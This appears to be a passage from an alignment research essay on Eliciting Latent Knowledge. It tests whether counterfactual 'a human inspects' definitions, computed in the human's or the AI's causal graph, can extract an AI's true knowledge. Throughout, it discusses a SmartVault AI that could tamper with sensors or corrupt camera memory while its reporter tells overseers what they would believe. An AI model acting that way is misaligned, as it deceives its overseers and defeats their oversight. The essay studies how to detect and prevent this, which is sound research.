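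In the case of the returning thief, specifying the time the guard must report on keeps a later return from changing the correct answer, but her report may still be wrong. Suppose the diamond is gone at noon, the guard sets out at 12:01, and the accomplice has put it back by the time she arrives at 12:11. If she assumes it has been there all along, the definition still gives the answer "present at noon" with probability 0.8. If returning the diamond breaks a seal on the stand, and she notices the broken seal half the time, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A faster guard would also help, since the accomplice would have less time to return the diamond.

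Lewis faced a similar question about whether a finkish disposition could vanish before it showed itself without some strange kind of instantaneous causation. He answered that many dispositions need time to work. A circuit breaker doesn't have to be instantaneous to save someone from electrocution, because electrocution requires the current to flow for a while. The guard's ten-minute walk likewise gives the accomplice time to act.

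The case is harder if the thieves anticipate the inspection. They might hear in the morning that someone has ordered one and return the diamond before noon. Lewis considered a similar case, in which an earlier event causes both the stimulus and the loss of the disposition, and the loss comes first. His imagined critic replies that we should suppose the stimulus happens while holding the actual past fixed, so that neither the earlier event nor the loss occurred. A do-operation works the same way, because setting I=1 leaves the causes of I unchanged. On a day when nobody ordered an inspection, we imagine a guard setting out at 12:01 anyway, without the thieves having been warned.

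This reply works only if an inspection can start at 12:01. A laboratory test may have to be booked the day before. If the booking counts as part of the inspection, the intervention begins before noon and the thieves can react to it in time. If it doesn't, we have to imagine technicians turning up though nobody sent for them, and it is less clear what they would do. The relevant start time is that of the first step anyone could notice.

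Inspections triggered by a coin flip have the same weakness, because conditioning on heads works only if the coin affects nothing except whether someone inspects. If the coin is flipped in the morning and the thieves learn the result, they can return the diamond by noon on exactly the days when someone will look. The inspection records would then make the vault look much safer than it is on other days.

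### Holding the diamond where it would have been

A different repair allows the inspection to happen but stops it from moving the diamond. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2001, provides the tool for this in its method for separating the ways one thing affects another. In one example, a drug gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's effect from the effect of the extra aspirin, Pearl asks what would happen if a patient took the drug but only as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. This is a nested counterfactual, because the amount of aspirin in one hypothetical situation comes from another.

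In the vault, the inspection plays the part of the drug and D the part of the aspirin. The repaired definition asks what an inspector would report if someone inspected but D had the value it would have had without an inspection. In Pearl's notation this is R with two subscripts, I=1 and D(I=0), where D(I=0) is the value D takes when nobody inspects. There are three steps:

1. Run the model with I=0 and record D. On a day when nobody inspected, this is simply where the diamond was.
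2. Run the model again with I=1, but keep D at the recorded value.
3. Read off the report.

In the returning-thief case, the first step gives D=0. The guard in the second step finds no diamond, and the probability of "present" falls from 0.8 to 0. On the six days with the telltale motor log, that probability returns from 5/6 to the correct 1/6.

We need to hold D at its own value for the day, not at one we choose. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug helps her if everyone has to take aspirin, but does nothing if she takes only the aspirin she would have taken untreated, which is none. Similarly, if we set D=1 ourselves, we would learn how inspectors describe diamonds, but not whether there is one in the vault today.

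*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that such counterfactuals give the same variable two possibly incompatible settings, each for different causal paths. Here, the inspector sees what an inspection would show, while the thieves act as if there were no inspection. A secret inspection would come close to this. Pearl gives a similar example, in which a firm wants to know what a decision would achieve if it could hide the decision from a competitor.

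Some questions allow nothing comparable. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that a quantity of this kind has empirical meaning only if it is clear how the intervention could be carried out. Nobody can stand in the vault while keeping it true that nobody has entered. The inspection is itself an entry, so there is no causal path between them to block, and the question about visitors needs the dated inspection instead.

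Experiments may not reveal the answer even when it makes sense. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out a condition that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved necessary in most settings. The treatment must not affect any variable that influences the outcome both along a path we keep and along a path we block. The guard's walk is such a variable, because it brings her to the stand and also alerts the lookout. Extra knowledge can get round this, such as knowing that guards never walk that way unless someone sends them. But an experimenter would still need to record where the diamond is on days when nobody looks, which the owner can't do. A complete causal model still gives the nested counterfactual a value, but it is hard to find out whether the model is right.

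Holding D fixed may also not be enough. Suppose that thieves who hear about a laboratory test replace the cheap fake with a better one, which passes with probability 0.6. D is 0 throughout, so holding it fixed doesn't prevent the swap, and the definition gives the answer "present" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.05. To prevent the swap, we would have to hold everything on the stand fixed.

### The repair needs a variable for the diamond

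Farquhar and colleagues' method for training agents with nested counterfactuals shows what the repair requires. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part and a delicate part. The delicate part, which might include a person's political beliefs, is hard for designers to write a reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate. They then train the agent on the effects its actions have by routes other than the delicate part. To calculate these effects, they hold the delicate part at its natural value, which is the value it would have had under some default action.

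In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the calculation treats the person as still blocking the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

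Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the natural value. Designers can simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or freeze that state at its starting value. Each method requires someone to have specified which variable is delicate. For political beliefs, the designers have to say where in the model the beliefs are, though they don't have to say which beliefs are good.

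The inspection definition has the same requirement. To carry out the repair inside the predictor, we run it once on the day as it was and once with an inspection, then copy the diamond's location from the first run into the second. We can do this only if we know which of the predictor's internal quantities record that location. Finding them takes the same rules that a direct translator needs, and the inspection definition was supposed to make those rules unnecessary.

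Once we have such rules, the inspection adds nothing useful, because we could apply them to the first run and read off the answer. If inspectors are accurate, the repaired definition always gives P(D=1 | e), the same result as asking about D directly. If they are inaccurate, it gives a worse answer. Suppose that five of the six days with the telltale log were theft days, and the thieves left a fake on each of the five. Asking about D directly gives 1/6, or about 0.17. The repaired definition gives 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.7 = 0.75 if inspectors only glance, and about 0.21 if they use a laboratory test.

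Martin warned of a similar circle in the theory of dispositions. If we say that a fragile glass would break if struck *other things being equal*, we have to spell out which things must stay equal, and we end up listing the glass's dispositions. Lewis objected that we can't avoid this by holding everything about the glass fixed, because a glass that kept its entire physical state through a blow could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would not break. Likewise, if we froze everything in the vault during the inspection, the light from the inspector's torch could not reach the stand and return, and she would see nothing.

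Lewis's own theory does not name the property that has to stay fixed. Simplified, the theory is that a thing has a disposition if it has *some* intrinsic property which, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. Applied to the vault, the definition would require some present property which, if it lasted, would lead an inspector to report a diamond, and the word "diamond" would appear only in the description of the report. An empty stand gives the vault no such property, even if an accomplice outside is ready to fill it.

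But Lewis accepted the surprising consequence that the same thing can have two opposite dispositions at once. A glass might have one property that would make it break and another that would remove the first as soon as someone struck it. The SmartVault could easily be like this, because its machinery is part of the vault. If the diamond were on the stand with a trapdoor beneath it, the vault would be disposed to produce both a report of "present" and a report of "absent". To choose between them, we would have to say that the diamond matters and the trapdoor doesn't. The theory also doesn't exclude fakes, since containing a good fake is another property of the vault that leads inspectors to report a diamond.

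A more modest repair holds everything inside the vault as it would have been without an inspection, but only until the inspector opens the door. This blocks the accomplice and the better fake, and still lets light travel normally once she is looking. Someone would have to find "the inside of the vault" and "the door opens" in the predictor's model, which may be much easier than finding "diamond". The repair fails if a trapdoor opens faster than the inspector can look. It also works only for questions about the contents of one closed room. If the owner asks whether anyone has copied the vault's access codes, there is no room to hold fixed, and she would again have to say which parts of the world the answer depends on.

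## Computing the answer in the human's own causal graph

Computing the inspection definition in the human's graph requires no translation, because the owner of the vault already has a causal model that includes the variables D, I and R. Nobody has to search a neural network for "diamond" or "inspects" before setting I to 1. But the answer is then only as good as the owner's own guess from the video.

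### Why the inspection cancels out

Let P_H stand for probabilities in the human's graph. The truthful answer is then P_H(R=1 under do(I=1), given e). Most owners would assume that looking at a diamond doesn't move it, so the graph has no path from I to D. They would also assume that inspectors report accurately, so R equals D whenever I is 1. The derivation below needs only these two assumptions and Pearl's three steps. It is not from the ELK literature.

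1. Use the evidence e to revise the background conditions, meaning everything outside the model that decides what the thieves, the alarm and the camera do. Each possible set of conditions u now has the probability P_H(u | e).
2. Set I=1 and leave the other rules alone. Whatever u is, the inspector now reports the diamond exactly when it is there, because R equals D whenever I is 1.
3. Since I doesn't affect D, the diamond is where it would have been without an inspection. So for every u, the report under do(I=1) equals the actual value of D.
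4. Add up the probabilities of every u that leads to a report of "present". These are exactly the conditions in which D is 1, so the total is P_H(D=1 | e).

P_H(R=1 under do(I=1), given e) = P_H(D=1 | e). The right-hand side is what the owner would believe after seeing the evidence. If the evidence is the video and the vault's actions, this is the answer a human simulator gives.

The cancellation also holds in the original example, where the answers were still correct because the table listed the true frequencies. It matters here because P_H contains only what the owner believes.

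Dropping the two assumptions doesn't fix the definition. Suppose the owner thinks thieves who fool the camera always leave a fake, which passes a glance with probability 0.7. Of the 860 quiet days with a diamond on camera, she expects inspectors to report a diamond on 855 + 5 × 0.7 = 858.5, so the answer rises from 0.994 to 0.998. The new answer is her forecast of a report rather than her belief about the diamond, but it comes from the same graph and evidence, and it is slightly further from the truth.

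### A pattern the owner sees but ignores

Christiano and colleagues describe a case where a person can see a computer repeatedly accessing one location in its memory but has no idea that this is a warning sign. Repeated accesses can corrupt neighbouring locations, and this might be the first step towards corrupting the camera.

Let X be 1 if this pattern appears and 0 if it doesn't. We can add X to the vault example using invented frequencies. The pattern appears in 98% of the thefts in which thieves fool the camera and in 0.1% of all other cases. The table covers a million days but counts only those when the alarm is quiet and the camera shows a diamond.

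| | Diamond there | Diamond gone | Probability that it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| X appears | 855 | 4,900 | 0.149 |
| X doesn't appear | 854,145 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| All these days | 855,000 | 5,000 | 0.994 |

Suppose X appears today. The owner's graph has no path between X and the thieves, the camera or the diamond, so X doesn't change her probability of 0.994 that the diamond is there. Someone whose graph connects X to tampering would put the probability at 0.149. Setting I=1 changes neither figure.

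In the earlier motor log example, the owner couldn't read the evidence. Here she has the same evidence as the AI and still gets the wrong answer, so showing her more data is not enough unless her causal graph also has the right arrows.

Her figure of 0.994 is correct on average, as the last row of the table shows, and a random sample of quiet days would support it. But the SmartVault's planner doesn't pick plans at random. If its own plans can produce X, a plan that corrupts the camera's memory and loses the diamond scores 0.994, the same as a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so the scoring doesn't steer the planner away from X.

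### The same failure with any two models

The problem extends beyond memory accesses. Suppose the human's model consists of a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a rule O that gives the video each history would produce. The AI's model has its own set S′, distribution P′ and rule O′, and has only the videos in common with the human's model.

A direct translator needs a map c from S′ to S, which takes each history in the AI's terms to the corresponding history in human terms.

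A human simulator in effect uses another map, c*, which requires no knowledge of how the two sets of histories correspond. Given a history from the AI's model, c* uses O′ to produce the video, then uses P and O to infer which human histories could explain it. For example, the diamond might be on its stand in one history, while in another thieves have it and the camera plays a perfect recording. The map c takes the second history to "diamond gone, camera fooled". Since both histories produce the same video, c* takes both to the same human belief, that the diamond is probably there.

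Computing the inspection definition in the human's graph amounts to using c*, because the AI's knowledge can enter that graph only through observations the two models share. Adding X to those observations doesn't help as long as X is irrelevant under P.

The map c* can also give a very different result when the AI's history changes only slightly. If the thieves' recording flickers enough for a person to notice, c* switches to "camera fooled", although the AI's histories with and without the flicker are almost identical and the diamond is gone in both. Such jumps might help detect c*, but looking for them requires a way to tell which of the AI's histories are similar in the relevant respects.

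Even c discards information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, c leaves the bacteria out, and the illness they cause looks like bad luck. This loss is tolerable in the vault example, because the owner can learn that her diamond is gone without understanding memory corruption. A more basic worry is that c may not exist. There is an intuitive reason to expect it to, since both models reflect the same reality, but Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise way to specify such functions, or even to say why they should exist.

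### Giving the owner a better graph

The owner would probably learn about X before long. Over 1,000 days, X appears about 50 times, and the alarm also rings on about 44 of those days. On those 44 days, the guards almost always find the diamond gone. If she kept records, she would soon add the missing arrow. This suggests computing the definition in an improved version of her graph. Christiano and colleagues discuss several ways to improve a human's model and give a counterexample to each.

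The mildest improvement is better inference in the graph she already has. This helps when she knows everything relevant but fails to think it through, as with the observer who overlooked one of a hundred software flaws. Better inference doesn't help with X, because 0.994 is already the result of perfect inference in her graph. Having a trusted human operate the vault and label the results doesn't help much either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person who corrupted the memory this way would probably have done so by chance, and would be as surprised as anyone watching.

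A more ambitious plan is to improve the graph by having AI assistants run experiments and explain the results. Once the owner understands X, the definition gives 0.149 on days when X appears. The derivation still applies, but now returns the belief of a better-informed owner. If she learned everything the predictor knew, the cancellation would do no harm.

The objection is that this might take too much computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes small changes that reduce the model's error, whether or not anyone understands them, while science adds only what people can understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second could take far more computation. They want a solution that needs only a little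 more computation than training the AI without it, so the owner's graph might have to stop improving well before it caught up with the predictor. They claim only that this is plausible, and leave open the possibility that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

We could instead use an automated search to choose the changes to the owner's graph. Imitative generalization, a speculative method, searches for the changes that would let humans, with AI assistance, make the best predictions, and penalises changes that humans consider improbable. This might find the arrow for X without the work of doing the science.

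But the graph that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the old labels but change what they refer to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. The inspection definition also requires the graph to keep I and R with their original meanings. If the variable labelled "a human inspects" now tracks the temperature in the guardroom, setting it to 1 still produces a number, but one unrelated to any inspection.

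People could still study the new graph and try to work out what its variables mean. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the simulation's code and a program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to recognise which parts correspond to familiar things. That may well be true, but finding such a correspondence is the same translation problem that using the human's graph was supposed to avoid.

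### Making the AI think in human terms

Developers could try to make the AI reason in human concepts instead of bringing the owner's graph up to the AI's level. The crudest way is to reward the AI during training for having internal variables that people can recognise. It might then develop variables that look meaningful but play no part in its forecasts. If the reward did force it to forecast in human concepts, it would lose any accuracy it could have gained from using other concepts, and a rival developer without this restriction could build a better predictor.

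It is usually more efficient to put the extra burden on the reporter than on the predictor. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute adds only another tenth of the predictor's. Restricting the predictor's concepts, however, can make every forecast worse.

A subtler design lets the AI keep its own concepts but makes it pass some of its work through a simulated human. Partway through a forecast, an encoder writes the predictor's current understanding into a fixed copy of the human's graph. The simulated human reasons from there, and a decoder passes her conclusions back to the predictor, which finishes the forecast. When the owner asks a question, the encoder writes the predictor's final understanding into that graph, and the reporter reads off the answer. The hope is that a simulated human with a false picture of the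 vault would contribute little to the forecast, so training would favour an encoder that gives her a true one. Developers can also randomise when the predictor passes its work to the simulated human, which makes it harder for the encoder to detect whether its output will be used for a forecast or an answer.

If this worked, the inspection definition would no longer reduce to the human simulator. On a day with X, the encoder would set the probability of D=1 to 0.149 instead of having the simulated human infer it from the video. Setting I=1 would then also give 0.149. The encoder would in effect be the map c, which training would have found because it improved the forecasts.

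An encoder can improve the forecasts without being c. It could use the predictor's model of the vault to compute what extra, imaginary cameras would record, and show that footage to the simulated human. In training scenes that people can understand, this might inform her as well as a direct translation would. In other scenes, a plan might fool the imaginary cameras too, and the encoder would show her the diamond even though it is gone and the predictor's model reflects that.

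A preference for less computation could also favour a bad encoder. Translation probably gets harder as the predictor grows more sophisticated, while the computation needed to simulate a human stays about the same. The encoder might therefore simulate a human watching the video, put her answers in the few variables that the reporter reads, and use the rest of the graph as scratch space for its own calculations. It might also misstate facts to compensate for errors in the simulated human's reasoning. In either case, D could hold a value that doesn't match what the predictor knows.

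The detour also takes time that the predictor could have used to compute in its own way. Developers could drop the detour after training and write only the predictor's final state into the human's graph. But the predictor might already have learned to compute in ways that are easier to encode but less accurate.

### The owner's arrows with the AI's probabilities

A compromise is to take only the arrows from the human's graph and get the probabilities from the AI. The owner knows that the diamond affects what the camera shows and what an inspector reports, and the AI knows how much X matters. If the AI supplies 0.149 for the probability of D=1, the definition gives the right answer. But the AI has probabilities for its own variables, and D may not be one of them. To get the probability of D=1 from the AI, we need to know which of its states count as "diamond present", which again requires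 c.

It isn't enough for the AI to supply probabilities only for things that both models contain, such as what the camera shows, and to compute the rest from the human's graph. The original version of the memory-access example, from Christiano and colleagues, shows why. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over all the situations considered, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. When X appears, the AI puts the probability of tampering at 49%, while the human leaves it at 1%. The AI therefore expects the diamond to look safe 50% of the time, while the human expects about 2%.

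Suppose we give the human the AI's figure of 50%. She can now tell that X makes a safe-looking video much more likely, but not whether it does so by protecting the diamond or by corrupting the camera. She had considered the two equally likely, so she assigns about 25% to each. In the AI's model, the chance that the diamond is safe is only 1%, so her estimate is 25 times too high even though she has the correct probability for what the camera shows.

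Her mistake does produce a detectable correlation in her answers. She almost never concludes that the vault both stopped the robber and tampered with the sensors, because either is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, each with a probability of 25%, they would occur together about 6% of the time. In the AI's model they are independent, so Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters whose answers contain this kind of correlation. However, they also describe a reporter that starts from the human's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious correlations disappear. This requires information about the direction in which the human's expectations are wrong, which a model somewhat better than the human's, but far smaller than the predictor, might be enough to provide.

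### When a human variable has no exact counterpart

In the vault example, it is clear what c should do, because the diamond is either there or gone. But a human's graph can also contain variables for things that don't exist. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its overseers attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. They wouldn't reject a solution to ELK for failing here, because the overseers' idea of miasma isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements, but they say how they would like the AI to answer.

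If ten people fall ill at a party, and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their word for something real that causes these clusters. But if a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not attribute the illness to miasma, even though the cluster looks the same.

In the overseers' own graph, the inspection definition gives the same answer for both parties. An inspector would find ten sick guests and report miasma each time. Actually sending someone wouldn't help, because she would interpret what she found using the same theory. An inspector in the vault can walk up to the stand and learn more than the video shows, whereas an inspector at the party can only count the sick guests again. Nothing she knows how to look for would distinguish miasma from poison.

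To tell the two parties apart, we need the AI's model, in which a virus spreads among the guests at one party and someone poisons them at the other. We also need a reason to match "miasma" with the virus. One rule would be that miasma is whatever usually causes clusters like these. If nearly all the clusters in the overseers' experience came from viruses, this rule gives the intended answers. If half came from contaminated wells, "miasma" would fit two processes equally well, and nothing in the overseers' graph would let us choose between them.

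## Computing the answer in the AI's own causal graph

The predictor may know things the owner doesn't. For example, it may know that a pattern of memory accesses precedes tampering, or that the guests at a party were poisoned rather than infected with a virus. If we compute the inspection definition in the predictor's graph, the answer can draw on that knowledge. But this requires setting "a human inspects" to 1, and the predictor's graph may have no such variable.

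### A world made of cells

To show that their arguments hold in a precise setting, Christiano and colleagues use the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a miniature world simple enough that they can write out both models. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

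The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they explain those numbers with a short list of object types. An object of type A has four cells and stays still, while one of type D has five and moves diagonally. People call anything more confusing "Active" or "Stable". As far as they can tell, objects become Active when they collide, and anything Active has a 10% chance of turning Stable at each step.

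The predictor has learned the rules for cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and uses them to forecast future counts. The rules define a causal graph with a variable for each cell at each step, and arrows into it from the same cell and its eight neighbours one step earlier. A real trained model is unlikely to contain such a tidy graph, so this is an easy case for the inspection definition.

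Suppose this world contains a vault, and the diamond in it is an object of type A. At the level of cells, the diamond is a two-by-two block, which never changes unless something disturbs it. If thieves move the block elsewhere in the same square without changing the total, the owner sees the same count as before, so a human simulator still answers that the diamond is on its stand.

A direct translator uses a function that converts the human name for an object into the pattern of cells that makes it up. To determine whether the diamond is on the stand at noon, it checks the noon grid in each remaining history for a block at the stand's location and adds up the probabilities of the histories where it finds one. The conversion has to be exact. A ring of four live cells around a dead one also stays still and adds four to the count, so people who see only counts can't tell it from a block. Whoever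 writes the conversion function has to decide whether the ring is a diamond or a fake.

### Writing an inspector into the grid

The inspection definition doesn't need the block's pattern. It takes three steps instead:

1. Stop each remaining history at noon.
2. Overwrite some of its cells so that a human sets out to inspect the stand.
3. Run the rules forward, check whether she reports a diamond, and add up the probabilities of the histories where she does.

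If the block is on the stand in histories with a total probability of 0.8, and the inspector is accurate and disturbs nothing, both methods give 0.8.

But for step 2 we need a pattern of cells that amounts to a human inspecting, and for step 3 we need to recognise the pattern that amounts to her report. The grid has no labels for either, so to find them we need the direct translator's conversion function again, now for "a human inspects" and "she reports a diamond" instead of "diamond".

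The predictor's usual inference can't do the editing, because it gives probability zero to any history that breaks the rules, such as one in which an inspector's cells appear from nowhere at noon. We have to run the rules forward from the edited grid ourselves. The edges of the edit also matter, because the new cells immediately interact with those around them. An inspector who overlaps the guardroom wall might turn Active and fall apart before she reaches the vault.

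### How much translation remains

The definition does save some work. A direct translator needs a conversion for every concept the owner might ask about, such as diamonds, fires and forged keys. An inspector already has those concepts, so one conversion of "a human inspects" could serve for many questions. Writing a pattern is also easier than recognising one. Recognising diamonds requires a rule that accepts every real one and rejects every fake, but putting an inspector into the grid might require only one pattern that works.

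We could avoid converting the report, which would leave only the inspection to convert. We could instruct the inspector to release an object of type D into an empty square if she finds the diamond, which would raise the count for that square by five. The predictor already forecasts counts, so we could read her answer from the forecast.

Replacing a four-cell diamond with a person who can walk, see and talk leaves fewer patterns to specify, but one of them is vastly longer. Christiano and colleagues assume that a converted pattern's description grows in proportion to the pattern's number of cells. The description of how human objects behave grows more slowly. So when objects consist of enough cells, the direct translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and training that favours simple reporters may select the simulator. The same problem arises with computing time, because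 the translator has to check every cell of a pattern.

Their example from more familiar physics supports the same conclusion. A predictor reasons about low-level physics, and a translator has to work out from that reasoning how many people are in a room. As more layers separate the predictor's model of the world from the human's (rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields), the translator may need ever more complex functions. Training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question doesn't solve this, because even that reporter's task can become more complicated than simulating a human.

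A predictor that forecasts what people do and say has to model them, so we might be able to borrow the person from it. Christiano and colleagues agree that a reporter could reuse this part of the predictor, but they are sceptical that this makes ELK easier, because a human simulator can reuse it just as well. We also can't locate the model of people just by knowing that the predictor has one. Developers could use their records to compare the predictor's state on days with and without inspections, but the comparison would pick out everything that tends to differ between such days, including the alarm that sends the guards in.

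The predictor may also model the world at too high a level to include an inspector. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to the beliefs or preferences of individuals. It might forecast quite well what people will say, but its model would contain no individual guard whom we could send into a particular vault at noon.

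The inspection definition can therefore reduce the number of concepts to translate, perhaps to one. I see no reason to expect that concept to be easier to translate than "diamond", and in the Game of Life it is much harder.

### One instruction, several interventions

A single working pattern for an inspector is enough only if it doesn't matter which pattern we choose. In the Game of Life, even "set the count in this square to four" doesn't determine the next count, because the rules apply to individual cells and we haven't said which four are alive. If the four live cells form a block, the next count is 4. If they form a row, the two ends die, the middle two survive, and four new cells come alive beside them, so the count is 6. If they are far apart, all of them die and the count is 0.

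*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes the general problem. A manipulation is ambiguous if setting one variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect. In the paper's hypothetical example, researchers find that high cholesterol appears to cause heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They do not know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it.

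| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Using a drug to set someone's total cholesterol to medium can lower or raise her risk, depending on how the drug changes HDL and LDL. A drug that produces high HDL and low LDL gives a probability of 0.1, and one that does the reverse gives 0.8. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48 with the frequencies in the example.

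Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers. We could give the full range, put probabilities on the underlying values, say "can't tell", or give one of the possible numbers as if it were the only one. They call the last answer misleading, but a randomised trial would produce it. A trial of a single drug might yield 0.1, and its results would not show that reaching the same total another way would have given 0.8.

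Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a probability of 0.3, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. The graph's arrows don't guarantee this, because the two probabilities only happen to be equal. An effect can also be determinate for one outcome but not another. In the same example, the probability of a different disease, which depends only on HDL, is still either 0.2 or 0.9.

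### Three inspections of an empty vault

As an invented example, suppose thieves have stolen the diamond, so the correct answer to "is the diamond there?" is no. "A human inspects" can be realised in three ways. The guards may announce a visit, which usually gives the thieves time to return the diamond, so the inspector reports it present with probability 0.9. A guard may go in silently and find an empty stand. Or someone may check the vault over a computer network that the thieves have compromised, in which case they are certain to see a diamond.

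To get a single answer, we have to give each realisation a weight and take the average:

| Realisation | Probability of "present" | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced visit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Silent visit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Check over the compromised network | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Answer** | | **0.64** | **0.19** |

In version 1, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, so the diamond is probably "there". In version 2, the answer is 0.09 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.19, so it probably isn't. The predictor's graph is the same in both versions. It determines what follows from each kind of inspection, but not how much weight to give each kind when we set I=1.

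If the diamond is on its stand and inspectors are accurate, all three realisations lead to a report of "present", so the weights make no difference. The weights matter when the realisations disagree, which in this example happens only after a theft. Someone who tested the definition only on days without thefts would therefore find that every choice of weights worked.

If all the weight goes to the network check, the definition turns back into the human simulator. The "inspector" is then a person watching a feed that the thieves control, so her report reflects what the sensors show.

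### Using the predictor's own frequencies

The predictor presumably assigns probabilities to the different ways an inspection could happen, and we could use those as the weights. If 60 of the last 100 inspections were announced visits, 30 were silent and 10 were done over the network, we get the weights in version 1.

These are the weights we would get by conditioning on I=1, so they bring back some of the problems of conditioning. In the cholesterol example, about 73% of people who happen to have a medium total have high LDL, which gives them an average risk of 0.61. We can't use that figure to predict the risk under a drug that always produces a medium total by raising HDL.

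The frequencies also depend on facts that have no bearing on whether the diamond is in the vault today, such as how guards arrange their visits on other days. If the guards switch to silent visits next year, the weights may move from version 1 to version 2, and the answer for an identical theft would then fall from 0.64 to 0.19.

Worse, the SmartVault's planner can influence the frequencies. Suppose a plan rings a bell whenever a guard gets up, so that every silent visit becomes an announced one. Announced visits then have a weight of 0.9 in both versions, and the answer for the empty vault rises to 0.91.

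### Making the smallest change

We could instead look for the smallest change to the predictor's current state that makes someone inspect. This has some appeal because a small change should preserve most of the predictor's information about the day, and because the method doesn't depend on what happens on other days.

In the Game of Life, a natural measure of an edit's size is the number of cells it flips. The smallest edit is then probably inside someone's head, where flipping a few cells makes her decide to check the vault. Suppose a clerk has the network feed one click away, and it takes 30 flipped cells to make him look, while it takes 50 to send a guard in silently. The rule then selects the clerk, and the answer is "present" with probability 1. The rule would select the guard if she needed fewer flips, but nothing about the number of flips favours the person who would find out the truth.

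It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example with three quantities, X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are background terms. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. We then want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3.

A do-operation replaces the rule for Y and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every rule and changes the background terms instead. X and Y's own term must now add up to 3, which they can do in infinitely many ways. Three of them are:

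| What changes | X | Y's own term | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Y's own term | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only X | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If we count how many background terms change, the first two rows tie for the smallest change but give different values for Z. If we add up the sizes of the changes, all three rows tie. If we add up their squares, the third row has the smallest total. So "the smallest change" could give a Z of 3, 3.5 or 4, depending on how we measure it.

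*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) applies this approach to deep learning models, tracing a counterfactual back to ideally small changes in hidden background variables. Someone still has to choose the probability distribution that the method requires over the changed values of these variables, given their actual values.

### Letting a human specify the inspection

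The owner could say what she means by an inspection. If she asks for a guard who walks in unannounced and looks with her own eyes, her description selects the silent visit, which gives the correct answer, 0, for the empty vault.

But her specification uses more human concepts, and someone has to find each one in the predictor's graph. "Unannounced" is especially hard to find because it concerns what the thieves know. Every condition she adds makes the translation problem larger, and some choices will still be left open, such as which guard goes and through which door.

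She also has to know which differences matter. Spirtes and Scheines point out that someone who manipulates total cholesterol may well not know that HDL and LDL exist. An owner who distrusts networks can rule out network checks without knowing that thieves have compromised this one. But she can't rule out a kind of tampering that no human has thought of, which is the kind ELK is supposed to help with.

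A more cautious approach is to give the whole range, the first of Spirtes and Scheines's four answers. The reporter would answer "present" only if every realisation led to that report. For the empty vault the range runs from 0 to 1, so the owner would at least know that something is wrong. The approach is less promising outside this example with three realisations, because an enormous number of cell patterns count as a human inspecting, and in some of them the human looks the wrong way or misspeaks. The range would then be wide on safe days too, unless someone first excluded the incompetent inspections, which would again require specifying them.

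Specification is much easier if "send a guard in" is already one of the predictor's inputs, because developers can then set it without searching for a person among the cells.

### Breaking the laws or changing the past

So far we have edited the grid at noon without asking how the edit could have come about. The Game of Life is deterministic, so if nobody inspected today, every earlier state of the grid already guaranteed that nobody would. A history with an inspection must either break the rules at some point or differ from the actual history at every earlier step, because two histories that obey the rules and match at one step match from then on. Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* describes the same consequence for any deterministic world.

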